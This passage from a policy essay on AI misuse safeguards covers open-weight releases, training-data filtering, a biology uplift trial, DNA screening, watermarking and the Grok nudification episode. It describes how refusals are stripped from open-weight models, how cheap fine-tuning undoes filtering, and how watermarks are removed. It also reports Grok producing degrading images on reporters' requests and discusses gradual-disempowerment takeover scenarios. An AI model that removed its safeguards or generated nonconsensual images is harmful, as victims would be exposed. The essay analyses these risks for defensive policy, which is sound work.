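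Judging each release by its marginal risk can understate the total harm from a series of releases. Once a capable open-weight model is public, releasing a similar one adds little risk. But if ten releases in a row each raise a harm by 5%, together they raise it by 63%, even though each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small.

### After the weights are public

The developer of an open-weight model can't filter what people do with it, close their accounts or patch their copies. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, adds that uncensored versions of popular open-weight models are already easy to find, and that removing a model's refusals reduces its abilities only slightly. He also points out that nobody can "unrelease" a model. Any protection against tampering therefore has to withstand techniques invented after the release.

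This limits what safeguards on closed models can achieve. According to Rescorla, the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and the best Chinese models have historically been about six months to a year behind the leading closed ones, although recent ones are competitive on certain tasks by some measurements. If a dangerous capability first appeared in closed models in January and in an open-weight model in September, even perfect filters on every closed model would hold back people who can run models on their own hardware for only eight months. Rescorla concludes that well-funded attackers will be able to use AI regardless of what the leading companies do, although they will have to use slightly older models and pay for their own hardware.

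Even an old model is good enough for writing fraudulent letters, so the lag hardly matters there. It matters more for abilities that no open-weight model has yet, because the delay gives people time to prepare.

A developer who is unsure about a model has good reason to hold back its weights when the possible harm is severe, because it can still publish them later but can't take them back once it has. Waiting has drawbacks too, since open weights let outside researchers study a model directly and prevent a few companies from controlling the technology.

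### Filtering what a model learns

If people can strip out a model's refusals, a developer might instead keep the model from learning dangerous facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

O'Brien and colleagues had another language model list key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Software then searched the training data for documents with at least two of these terms. About 92% had fewer and were kept without further checks, so a slower and more accurate classifier needed to read only the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. To be cautious, they left every document with two or more terms out of the main phase of training. They used the classifier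 to keep harmless ones only in the final phase of one version.

The researchers tested the models on facts that are related to biological threats but fairly harmless in themselves. On the harder of two tests, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their other abilities did not measurably suffer. The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them (training them further) on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models that had learned the facts and then received protective training. Circuit breaking, a leading kind of protective training, scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, but the same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models.

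A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and such a passage used together. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without a model, so the model may add little.

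O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but not for general tendencies such as abusive language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere in its training data.

The protection now looks cheap to undo. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filter in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already has suitable text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues had named that text as the likely obstacle, because the dataset and test questions they used had cost over $200,000 to make.

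Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text. Developers usually release these models with open weights. The team trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. These filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at tasks involving viral proteins and about as good at the rest. The gap on viral tasks widened as the models got larger. In predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the filtered models improved with size only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones.

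But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) had already warned that attackers might recover filtered abilities this way. The most expensive case cost between $47 and $79. The cost rose with model size, so it could be much higher for the largest models, though nobody has shown that.

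Developers may be able to do better than filtering alone. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered text and periodically adjusted it during training to make it worse at predicting the unwanted material. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a model protected only by filtering. They tested this on medical knowledge, which a parent with a dosing question would want a model to keep. If the same multiple applied to the protein models, the most expensive attack would cost about $1,600, which might deter a curious student but not an organised group. For now, filtering mainly stops people who lack the data or skill to fine-tune a model.

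### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much chatbots help beginners with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone worked alone, without instruction, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants tried to make a type of virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

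The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. In the AI group 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference means very little. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group would succeed. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it can't show that the models made no difference.

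Other results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and 69% of its members kept cells growing, compared with 55% of the others. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62.

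These ratios set an upper limit on T. If AI multiplies successes by 1.42, completely removing novices' access to the models would prevent 1 − 1/1.42, or 30%, of those successes. With a ratio of 2.62 it would prevent 62%, and with a ratio of 0.74 it would increase successes. This is only a rough guide, because a novice who succeeds at one task is still far from having a weapon.

The models failed to help people partly because laboratory work depends on manual skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a beginner may not recognise these errors. A trained biologist would catch more of them and might gain more from the same model.

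Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. On the other hand, the organisers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

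### Screening orders for DNA

The organisers supplied ready-made DNA, among other materials. Laboratories commonly order DNA from companies that build it to a given sequence. These companies can screen orders with software that compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, staff check who the customer is and why they want the DNA, and can refuse to make it.

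Screening DNA orders doesn't depend on how the customer learned what to order. A person who switches from a closed chatbot to an open-weight one, or to a textbook, still needs the DNA. The company selling it also has much better information than a chatbot conversation provides, because it sees the exact sequence, the customer's name and the delivery address. And screening doesn't affect the many people who ask a chatbot about viruses and never order DNA.

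Displacement can still occur between suppliers. Suppose companies with 80% of the market screen perfectly. If dangerous buyers chose a company at random, screening would stop 80% of their orders. A buyer who looks for a company that doesn't screen could make d close to 1. Covering every supplier therefore matters more than making one supplier's software slightly more accurate, and voluntary agreements are unlikely to cover them all.

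Rescorla mentions that models might help people design variants of known pathogens that the screening would miss. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help screening systems recognise dangerous sequences. If both claims are right, restricting specialised biological models could help keep the screening effective, though it may do little to stop people learning ordinary laboratory skills.

An earlier defence also prevents less harm when a later one is strong. If 100 attempts would all succeed without safeguards, a safeguard on the model with the 48% effect calculated above prevents 48 of them. If screening stops 90 of the 100, the same safeguard prevents only about 5 of the remaining 10, but the model still refuses just as many questions from honest biologists. This is the reason for Anderljung and Hazell's first condition. The calculation assumes that the two defences fail independently, which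 is doubtful, because someone who can get around the first is probably better than average at getting around the second.

### The case for defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor argue from such cases that the main defences against misuse have to be downstream of the model, where an attacker uses what it produced. Against phishing, they would rely on email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training. These defences developed over decades against human attackers, and they work whether a person or a model wrote the email. They accept that training a model to refuse can hinder casual attackers. But they oppose policies that try to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, because a society that relies on this is badly exposed if a model's weights leak. Such policies could also deprive defenders of tools they need.

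Rescorla similarly argues that most of the defence has to take place in the physical world, because nobody can keep open-weight models from people who want to build weapons. Governments can restrict the ingredients, watch for people who try to buy them, look for suspicious synthesis orders, and use the police and intelligence services.

The main objection is that some harms have no adequate downstream defence. Anderljung and Hazell make this point about chemical weapons, where an attacker can choose among countless targets and the police need to act while the attack is still being planned. A pathogen that spreads between people could be worse, because arresting whoever released it would not contain it.

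In biology, the two sides disagree less than this suggests. DNA screening is downstream of the chatbot but well before the harm, while an attacker is still gathering capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor want to address biological risks at that stage. Anderljung and Hazell think screening orders for chemicals is probably even more important than restricting the software that designs toxins. The two sides differ over whether to restrict the models as well. Narayanan and Kapoor include removing dual-use abilities from a model among the measures that, with limited exceptions, make society less resilient.

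Their argument is strong where defenders need the same ability as attackers, as with finding flaws in software. It is weaker for detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens, which few people need for legitimate work. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could filter out such knowledge and let trusted users look it up in a separate database, so defenders would not lose it. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) recommends combining limits on publishing the weights of the most powerful models with criminal penalties and better protection for likely targets. This combination seems right for a harm as severe and irreversible as a pandemic, provided that the restrictions on models don't become an excuse to postpone the screening.

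Restricting a model may not work even where downstream defences are weak. In 2025, a mother paid $15,000 after a caller used a deepfake of her daughter's voice to say that the daughter was in legal trouble. Rescorla explains that people have no widely accepted way to check who is calling them, and he expects no complete or easy solution to this kind of fraud. If one company stopped its model from imitating voices, fraudsters could use another company's. Better ways to verify callers would help against fraudsters whichever model they used, and against the human impersonators who were doing this before AI.

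## Harms that no single output causes

Before chatbots, a freelance programmer could show an employer that she was serious by writing an application that closely fitted the job. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied such applications on Freelancer.com, where employers post small coding jobs and workers reply with a short proposal and a price. A proposal that fitted the job better by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $26 cut in price. Employers had reason to value fit, because tailoring a proposal took effort and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job. After language models spread, employers paid much less attention to fit, and a well-fitted proposal no longer predicted that the worker would complete the job.

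In an invented example, 100 people apply for a job, and 20 of them are strong applicants. All 20 write well-tailored cover letters, and so do 10 of the weak applicants. An employer who picks at random among the well-tailored letters has a 67% chance of hiring a strong applicant. That chance falls to 65% if one more weak applicant uses a chatbot to write such a letter, and to 20% if all the remaining weak applicants do. Each additional letter helps its sender and lowers the employer's chance by no more than about two percentage points.

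A guardrail that checks job application letters one at a time has nothing to block, because the letters can all be honest and accurate. Fraudulent debt letters are also hard to recognise, but a hidden fact makes each one harmful, and a chatbot given that fact could refuse to write it. More context wouldn't help with the job applications. If the chatbot refused to help one applicant, he would lose his chance and hiring would hardly improve.

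Galdin and Silbert estimated the total effect by simulating the market with a model fitted to data from before chatbots. In the simulation, if proposals carry no information, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fall by 5%. Employers are about as well off as before, because lower wages make up for weaker workers. The simulated harm falls mainly on skilled workers, while some others gain.

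Employers can also adapt. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an online labour platform that gave some workers an AI tool for cover letters. The correlation between a well-fitted letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and employers relied more on work histories. Work histories may be a poor replacement. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics employers could see on a worker's profile, such as reputation, accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability.

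### Harms without a responsible developer

The decline in hiring fits what Shah and colleagues call a structural risk, which by definition one company's filter could not have prevented. The definition doesn't settle whether the same filter would work if many companies adopted it. If every chatbot refused to write job applications, the applications might regain their value as a signal to employers. But no developer can make that happen alone, which is why Shah and colleagues look to norms and institutions.

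Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, reach a similar view by asking who is accountable. They sort society-wide harms from AI by whether a single group created the technology, and whether that group expected or intended the harm. In their first category, no group is primarily responsible. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies reacted to each other and within minutes wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market. People later reversed the damage.

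In one fictional story, companies adopt software that does their managers' work, and those that keep people in charge lose business to faster competitors. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, until they can mine, build and transport everything they need without human workers or customers. By the time people agree that this "production web" is using up farmland and drinking water, they depend on it too heavily to switch it off. The story illustrates how such a harm could happen, but gives no estimate of how likely it is. Each company makes a decision that its owners would approve, so a safeguard that checks whether a system follows its owner's wishes would not detect a problem.

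These harms may seem less tractable than they are because they have been neglected. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), most work on AI safety concerns the robustness, interpretability or alignment of a single system. Engineers have therefore had less practice with harms from interactions between systems, so a poor record so far is weaker evidence of intractability than it would be after decades of trying.

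### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies in this way, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
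3. If AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when a company uses its wealth to influence the law.
6. If all of them drift together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

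The argument depends mostly on the second step. A government funded by taxes has a reason to keep its citizens productive, and one that relies on human soldiers has to worry that they will refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits with today's oil states, which can be less responsive to their citizens. Replacing lost wages with a state income for everyone could make this worse, because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent this drift, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

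Critics have challenged several of these steps. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* points out that the argument assumes institutions serve people well enough today to correct their own mistakes. If they don't, proposals that rely on this capacity rest on a false assumption. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that many people could lose power but sees little reason why everyone would. It argues that a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful countries, and that their AI systems, if aligned, would warn them that they were heading for disaster. They would then have little reason to keep competing until they lost power themselves. This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity loses control, but it offers less reassurance to everyone outside that small group. Rivals who all receive the same warning may also fail to agree on who should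 slow down first.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People form movements, pass laws and refuse to use things, so he expects a society to resist long before it becomes powerless. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to sway policy and public opinion. Neither side can say how strong these two forces would be. Jedlička's alternative isn't especially reassuring, since he expects that the mere anticipation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict.

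Better technology for individuals might restore some of the balance. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. A later essay by one of them, *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, explains why he expects these to help only a little. Companies and states would have delegates too, and could pay for much more computing power. At present a person can sometimes outwit a large company, because the company also relies on human brains. That would no longer be true if a cheap personal model faced the company's best one. A company's delegates could also share information and work towards a single goal, while people's personal delegates would pursue many different ones. He concludes that people would still need something like a state that is committed to protecting their influence.

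### Six routes to harm in reported incidents

The evidence for gradual disempowerment is mostly argument. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) offers more concrete evidence about harms that have already happened. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Hoffmann works, had analysed more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database, tracing the events between an AI system's use and the harm. Hoffmann identified six recurring mechanisms and then checked them against a random sample of 200 incidents.

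| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | Systems that select military targets |
| Misuse | A user turns an ordinary system to a harmful purpose | State-backed hackers using ChatGPT for phishing |
| Attack | Someone makes the system behave against its policies | Jailbreaks |
| AI failure | The system makes errors or is biased | Software in Arkansas that miscalculated home-care hours for over 19% of recipients |
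| Failure of human oversight | The people in charge miss or accept the system's errors | Wrongly cancelled British visas |
| Integration harm | The system works as intended but damages the setting it operates in | Starbucks software that gave staff unpredictable shifts |

AI failures were the most common, with 89 of the 200 incidents. Better testing and better models could help with many of these. But Hoffmann warns against relying on measures aimed at the model alone, which would miss integration harms and failures of oversight in particular. She also warns against using a model's general capability to predict how much harm it will do, since many of the incidents involved simple, single-purpose systems.

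The sample probably understates cumulative harm because the database depends on news reports, which cover striking events more often than dull ones such as bad shift schedules. Hoffmann also notes that some harms, such as the effects of overreliance on AI in education, never take the form of an incident.

The British visa case involved an English test for immigrants. The company that ran the test used voice recognition to look for people who took it for someone else. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. The company declared a result invalid only if two employees agreed, but they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled visas based on these decisions. More accurate software would have prevented much of the harm, and so would a supervisor who questioned whether nearly every candidate was cheating.

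In other cases, greater accuracy would have made less difference. Chicago's police installed microphones that detect gunfire. An evaluation found that over six years the system sent officers out about 70 times a day, and that officers reached emergency callers more slowly and made fewer arrests on arrival. Even a perfect detector would take officers away from other calls. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many officers the city has and what else they would be doing.

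Researchers call this view sociotechnical because it holds that the harm depends on an organisation's staffing, training and incentives as well as its software. It leads to different remedies, such as working with the people a system will affect to assess its effects before adoption, or letting them appeal to a human reviewer. But social remedies can fail too. Hoffmann cites research in which people who knew little about AI relied on it too much, while people who knew more distrusted it so much that their decisions became less accurate.

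### What engineers can do once there is a rule

Starbucks could have fixed its schedules with a fairly small change to the software. The program kept labour costs down, and an engineer could have required it to give every worker two weeks' notice. But neither the company nor a legislature had decided that workers' need for notice should limit the savings. Shah and colleagues make a similar point when they say that alignment research would let governments hold models even to "fuzzy specifications". A regulator could require "reasonable notice" without defining it for every case, if developers can train a model to apply such a standard reliably.

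After the flash crash, US regulators adopted a rule of this kind, which requires exchanges to pause trading in a share if its price moves too far too quickly. The safeguard is software, but it runs at the exchange, where all the trades come together, rather than in any one company's trading program. A job website is in a similar position. It could limit each worker to ten applications a month, which would reduce the flood and show that an applicant is interested enough to use one of the ten. An employer might still need a short paid trial to find out whether the applicant can do the job.

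Developers can also design systems to take account of how many people they serve, which Critch and Russell call scope sensitivity. If a chatbot sends a million users to Central Park for lunch, the park becomes crowded, even though the same recommendation would give a single user a pleasant walk. A developer that sees all million requests can spread them over 100 parks, with 10,000 people in each. If the requests are split among ten companies, the companies have to share information with their competitors or accept an outside body that collects it.

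Measurement across users can reveal harms that are invisible in any one conversation. Critch and Russell imagine an email assistant that learns to make people anxious about offending each other, because anxious users accept more of its suggestions. Its developer tracks how much people use it but never asks how they feel about their email. A regular survey could have caught the problem within months. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for whole societies, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They admit that it is hard to find a reference point for how well a society serves its people, so if AI systems made 30% of those decisions, a government could not judge from that figure alone whether to act.

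### Provenance marks

Provenance marks, which record where a text, picture or recording came from, are a useful test of whether technical measures can reduce harms that no single output causes. One false picture may do little damage, but people who see thousands may stop believing genuine ones. A filter that judges pictures one at a time cannot prevent that. A reliable mark might, because it would let people tell false pictures from genuine ones.

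One kind of mark is a signed record attached to a file that states what made it, as in Content Credentials, a standard backed by Adobe, Microsoft and others. The signature makes the record hard to alter, but anyone can remove it by taking a screenshot. The other kind is a watermark, which is part of the content. In a common method for text, a secret key determines which half of the vocabulary is on a list that changes with every word, and the chatbot is set to pick listed words more often. Someone with the key can then detect the watermark by counting those words.

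Suppose a letter has 200 words. A human writer would use about 100 words from the list by chance, while the chatbot uses 130. A person would reach 130 less than once in 50,000 letters, so a count that high is very strong evidence that the chatbot wrote the letter. If an applicant then rewrites half of the letter, the count falls to about 115, which a human writer reaches about once in 50 letters. An employer who rejected every letter with a count of 115 or more would wrongly reject about 20 of every 1,000 people who had written their own.

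Applicants would have good reason to do this rewriting if employers preferred unmarked letters. They aren't malicious, but they would adapt to the safeguard much as a fraudster does, so it would face thousands of adversaries even though the harm began without one. And if nearly everyone left the mark in place, employers would learn from it only that nearly everyone uses a chatbot.

Watermarks survive better in images than in short texts, but people can remove them from images too. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the watermark and no access to the detector. After the attack, the detector for the most resistant scheme tested recognised only 43% of the images. Forgery may be a worse problem than removal, since a politician could put an AI watermark on a genuine recording that embarrasses him.

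Low adoption limits the benefit of watermarking even when nobody attacks the marks. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in only a minority. Anyone who runs an open-weight generator can also switch off its watermark. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 pictures come from AI, 40% of those come from generators that add marks, and 80% of the marks survive. A checker then finds 96 marked pictures. Of the 904 without a mark, 204 still come from AI, so finding no mark lowers the chance that a picture is AI-generated only from 30% to 23%.

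The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. This should raise the 40%, but it will do less about people who remove marks on purpose. Marking genuine material avoids part of this problem, because a newspaper or a tax office wants to keep its signature on. A pensioner whose email program checked for the tax office's signature could ignore an unsigned demand, whether a person or a chatbot had written it. But this helps only once nearly every genuine sender signs, and a government or an industry body would need to get them to do so.

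### Harms that people notice late

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o because it noticed the problem within days. Engineers get no such early signal from a harm that takes years to appear. Suppose an AI product would do the same amount of damage every year for ten years, and a repair would stop all further damage as soon as people noticed the problem. The repair prevents 90% of the damage (T = 0.9) if they notice after one year, but only 40% (T = 0.4) if they notice after six. In those six years, a company that releases a new version every three months will have released 24, and it may not know which change caused the harm.

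Testing before release doesn't prevent these harms if they depend on how people come to use the product. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers a system that can only give advice. A developer might check at launch that no single answer could do much harm. But the system's influence grows as its user stops questioning it, so a single answer could later do more harm than it could at launch. Critch and Russell give a similar example, in which an advice chatbot does well in a six-month trial. The trial included no groups of friends, who take the advice much more seriously when they all get the same advice.

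Delay is less of a problem when people know the cause. Small amounts of lead in food slowly damage people's mental health, and people can't detect them when they eat. Critch and Russell point out that regulation has dealt with this by having inspectors test the food rather than wait for people to become ill. An equivalent for AI would need evidence that something measurable today, such as how often users follow advice without checking it, leads to a particular harm later. Researchers have little such evidence so far. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests long-term studies and forecasting methods to detect a slow loss of human control over military systems, which might otherwise go unnoticed until commanders had given up their authority.

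When a harm is irreversible, intervention has a deadline. If nobody can stop the damage after the fifth year, noticing it in the sixth gives a T of 0. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates two conditions for disempowerment: people lose their influence, and they have no realistic way to get it back. The second may be easier to prevent than the first. A tax office that hands its work to AI could keep enough trained staff and working records to take the work back, and practise doing so once a year. This costs money and brings no visible benefit in most years, so managers under pressure to save will be tempted to drop it.

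## Three mixed cases: intimate images, cyberattacks and prompt injection

Nearly every feature of the wrong dose makes it easy for an engineer to address, and nearly every feature of the fraudulent letter makes it hard. Many other harms are mixed. The relevant questions are whether anyone can define the harm exactly, whether the system can detect it, whether anyone adapts to the safeguard, whether there is a place to stop it, and whether a single output or action causes it. The answers differ for nonconsensual sexual images, cyberattacks and prompt injection. Developers had to deal with all three in 2026, so the answers can be compared with what happened.

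### Intimate images and consent

A nudifier is an AI tool that turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a nude or sexual one. Whether this does harm depends mainly on whether the person agreed, which a model has no general way to check. Rescorla says this makes it difficult to build a model that produces some explicit images and refuses others that look much the same. But software can detect nudity, so he thinks a company that runs a model on its own servers could probably stop it from producing most explicit images of any kind.

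Such a company would also refuse some people who have consent, such as an adult who wants a nude picture of herself. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 of every 100 requests to undress someone in a photograph lack that person's consent. Refusing all 100 blocks nine harmful requests for each legitimate one. If one in a thousand requests for a debt letter comes from a fraudster, refusing them all turns away 999 honest people for each fraudster. The model can't tell which requests are harmful in either case, but a blanket refusal is acceptable only for the images.

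Two other factors also make this harm easier to prevent. A hosted model makes every picture on the company's own servers, where a filter can inspect it. A single picture is enough to humiliate someone, so the filter can look for the harm in each picture separately. But people who want intimate images will reword their requests or try another tool, which makes prevention harder. Overall, these factors suggest that a company with a hosted image generator could prevent most of the harm done with it.

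### What Grok generated

xAI had built its chatbot Grok into the social network X, where users could ask it to alter photographs that other people had posted. Grok then published the results on X. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress people.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH classified 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, which implies about three million sexualised images in eleven days. A news report published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) adds that 101 images in the sample showed sexualised children, which implies more than 23,000 overall. The New York Times analysed 525,000 of Grok's images with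 two AI models, one to find images of women and the other to detect sexual content, and reviewed a selection by hand.

With this sample size, the 65% is precise to within about one percentage point. The estimate for children rests on only 101 images, so chance alone could put it anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Misclassified images could cause larger errors than chance. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the CCDH cautioned that it had not examined the prompts or original photographs, or determined whether the people shown had consented. The three million may therefore include images of people who had agreed, or who don't exist.

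### Restrictions on Grok, and the tests that followed

On 9 January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Fortune (2026) notes that their card details should, in theory, make them easier to identify if they misuse the feature. This kind of account check might deter some people, but it doesn't stop a subscriber from using the feature to undress a colleague in a photo.

Five days later, xAI announced a restriction on what the images could show. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images* (2026), nobody, including subscribers, would be able to use the Grok account to edit images of real people so that they appear in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The company also said it would geoblock such images where they are illegal.

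The Verge soon found that people in the United Kingdom, one of those places, could still use X's own apps and websites to undress real women in images (TechSpot, 2026). The separate Grok app reportedly still allowed this too (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

Reuters ran a more systematic test, reported in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, using invented stories in which the person pictured had not consented. In mid-January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, including 17 where the reporter had said the image would be used to degrade the person. In late January, it complied with 29 of 43. The fall from 82% to 67% may be an improvement, but with so few requests it could also be chance.

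ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time. A lack of information can't explain why Grok didn't, because the reporters had told it the one fact that a model usually lacks. The answers to the five questions correctly indicated that a hosted model could refuse to make these images. They didn't indicate that Grok would keep making them, because none of the questions covers how much effort a company will put into stopping a harm.

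The restrictions did have some effect. Reuters found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing as many images. That matters to victims, because an image posted under a victim's own photograph can reach people she knows. But nobody has published a comparable count of the images people made privately afterwards, so T for the restrictions is unknown.

### Nudifier websites and open-weight models

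Some websites exist only to use AI to undress people in images. Their developers are selling the harm, so these sites are an example of what Hoffmann calls harm by design. 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026) cites research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue that mapped 181 such sites, which together averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026.

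Refusals built into the underlying model do little to restrain such a business. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that at least two leading sites send customers' photographs to a model labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone who runs a copy can train it to stop refusing. People can also run image models on their own computers, and Rescorla expects this to become easier as models improve.

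Closing one site may not help much either. Mr. Deepfakes, a large site, shut down in 2025 after press coverage and a new American law against non-consensual intimate images. Rescorla cites research indicating that activity moved to other sites and did not fall overall.

He still recommends concentrating on mainstream platforms. They have commercial reasons to keep this material off their services, and many people who would click a button on X won't go looking for a specialised site. Grok's three million images are some evidence for this, since nudifier sites were available all along. We don't know how many of those users later moved to such sites.

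### The European ban

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, prohibits AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or sexual images of children. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The maximum penalty for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). According to *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’* (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, 2026), the ban covers people who create false intimate images as well as the companies that develop the systems.

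The law defines the harm in some detail. As Mantzarlis summarises it, the ban covers realistic media that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activities, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A picture of someone in a bikini may fall outside this definition, even though such pictures helped bring the law about. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* says the ban followed outrage over Grok, whose images included false ones of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

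A system can stay on the market if it has adequate technical safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) lists refusal training, content classification and abuse detection among the measures the rules require. The ban may therefore also cover ordinary image generators. 444 quotes the law firm Taylor Wessing, which expects this if a generator lacks suitable protection and people can predictably use it to make intimate images without significant technical changes.

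On the day the ban took effect, Mantzarlis and his colleague Benjamin Shultz could still open nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites from Germany and Italy. They tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a woman. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began generating a nude version without payment, and six showed the result for free. The main precaution was a box that users ticked to say they had consent. The sites can't verify this, and a user who lacks consent has an incentive to tick the box anyway.

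Because the researchers didn't want to digitally undress a real person, they couldn't prove what the sites would do with a real photograph. They suggest that regulators get full access to the sites' image processing, or set up a legal way to test the sites with photographs donated for the purpose.

A test on the first day is weak evidence of what enforcement will achieve. UA.News reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still hadn't appointed the regulators responsible for the AI Act, and that eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. Intervening outside the sites may be more promising. Mantzarlis found that the sites rely on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta carried advertisements for the platform behind one of them. On 2 December, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping nudifiers off their services. An app store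 only has to recognise an app that offers to undress people, which is far easier than judging whether anyone in a picture consented.

### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack often begins with a flaw in a program. Maintainers who want to repair the flaw and attackers who want to use it to break in can both ask a model to search the same code for it, and they need the same answer.

A law can define a break-in fairly exactly as entering a computer without its owner's permission. But the model usually can't check permission, just as it usually can't check consent. Finding a flaw also does no damage until somebody uses it, often in a long series of actions. And unlike a ban on explicit images, a refusal to help anyone look for flaws would do serious harm, because defenders would lose the tool too. Rescorla says it is unclear how well companies can train models to distinguish security research from attacks.

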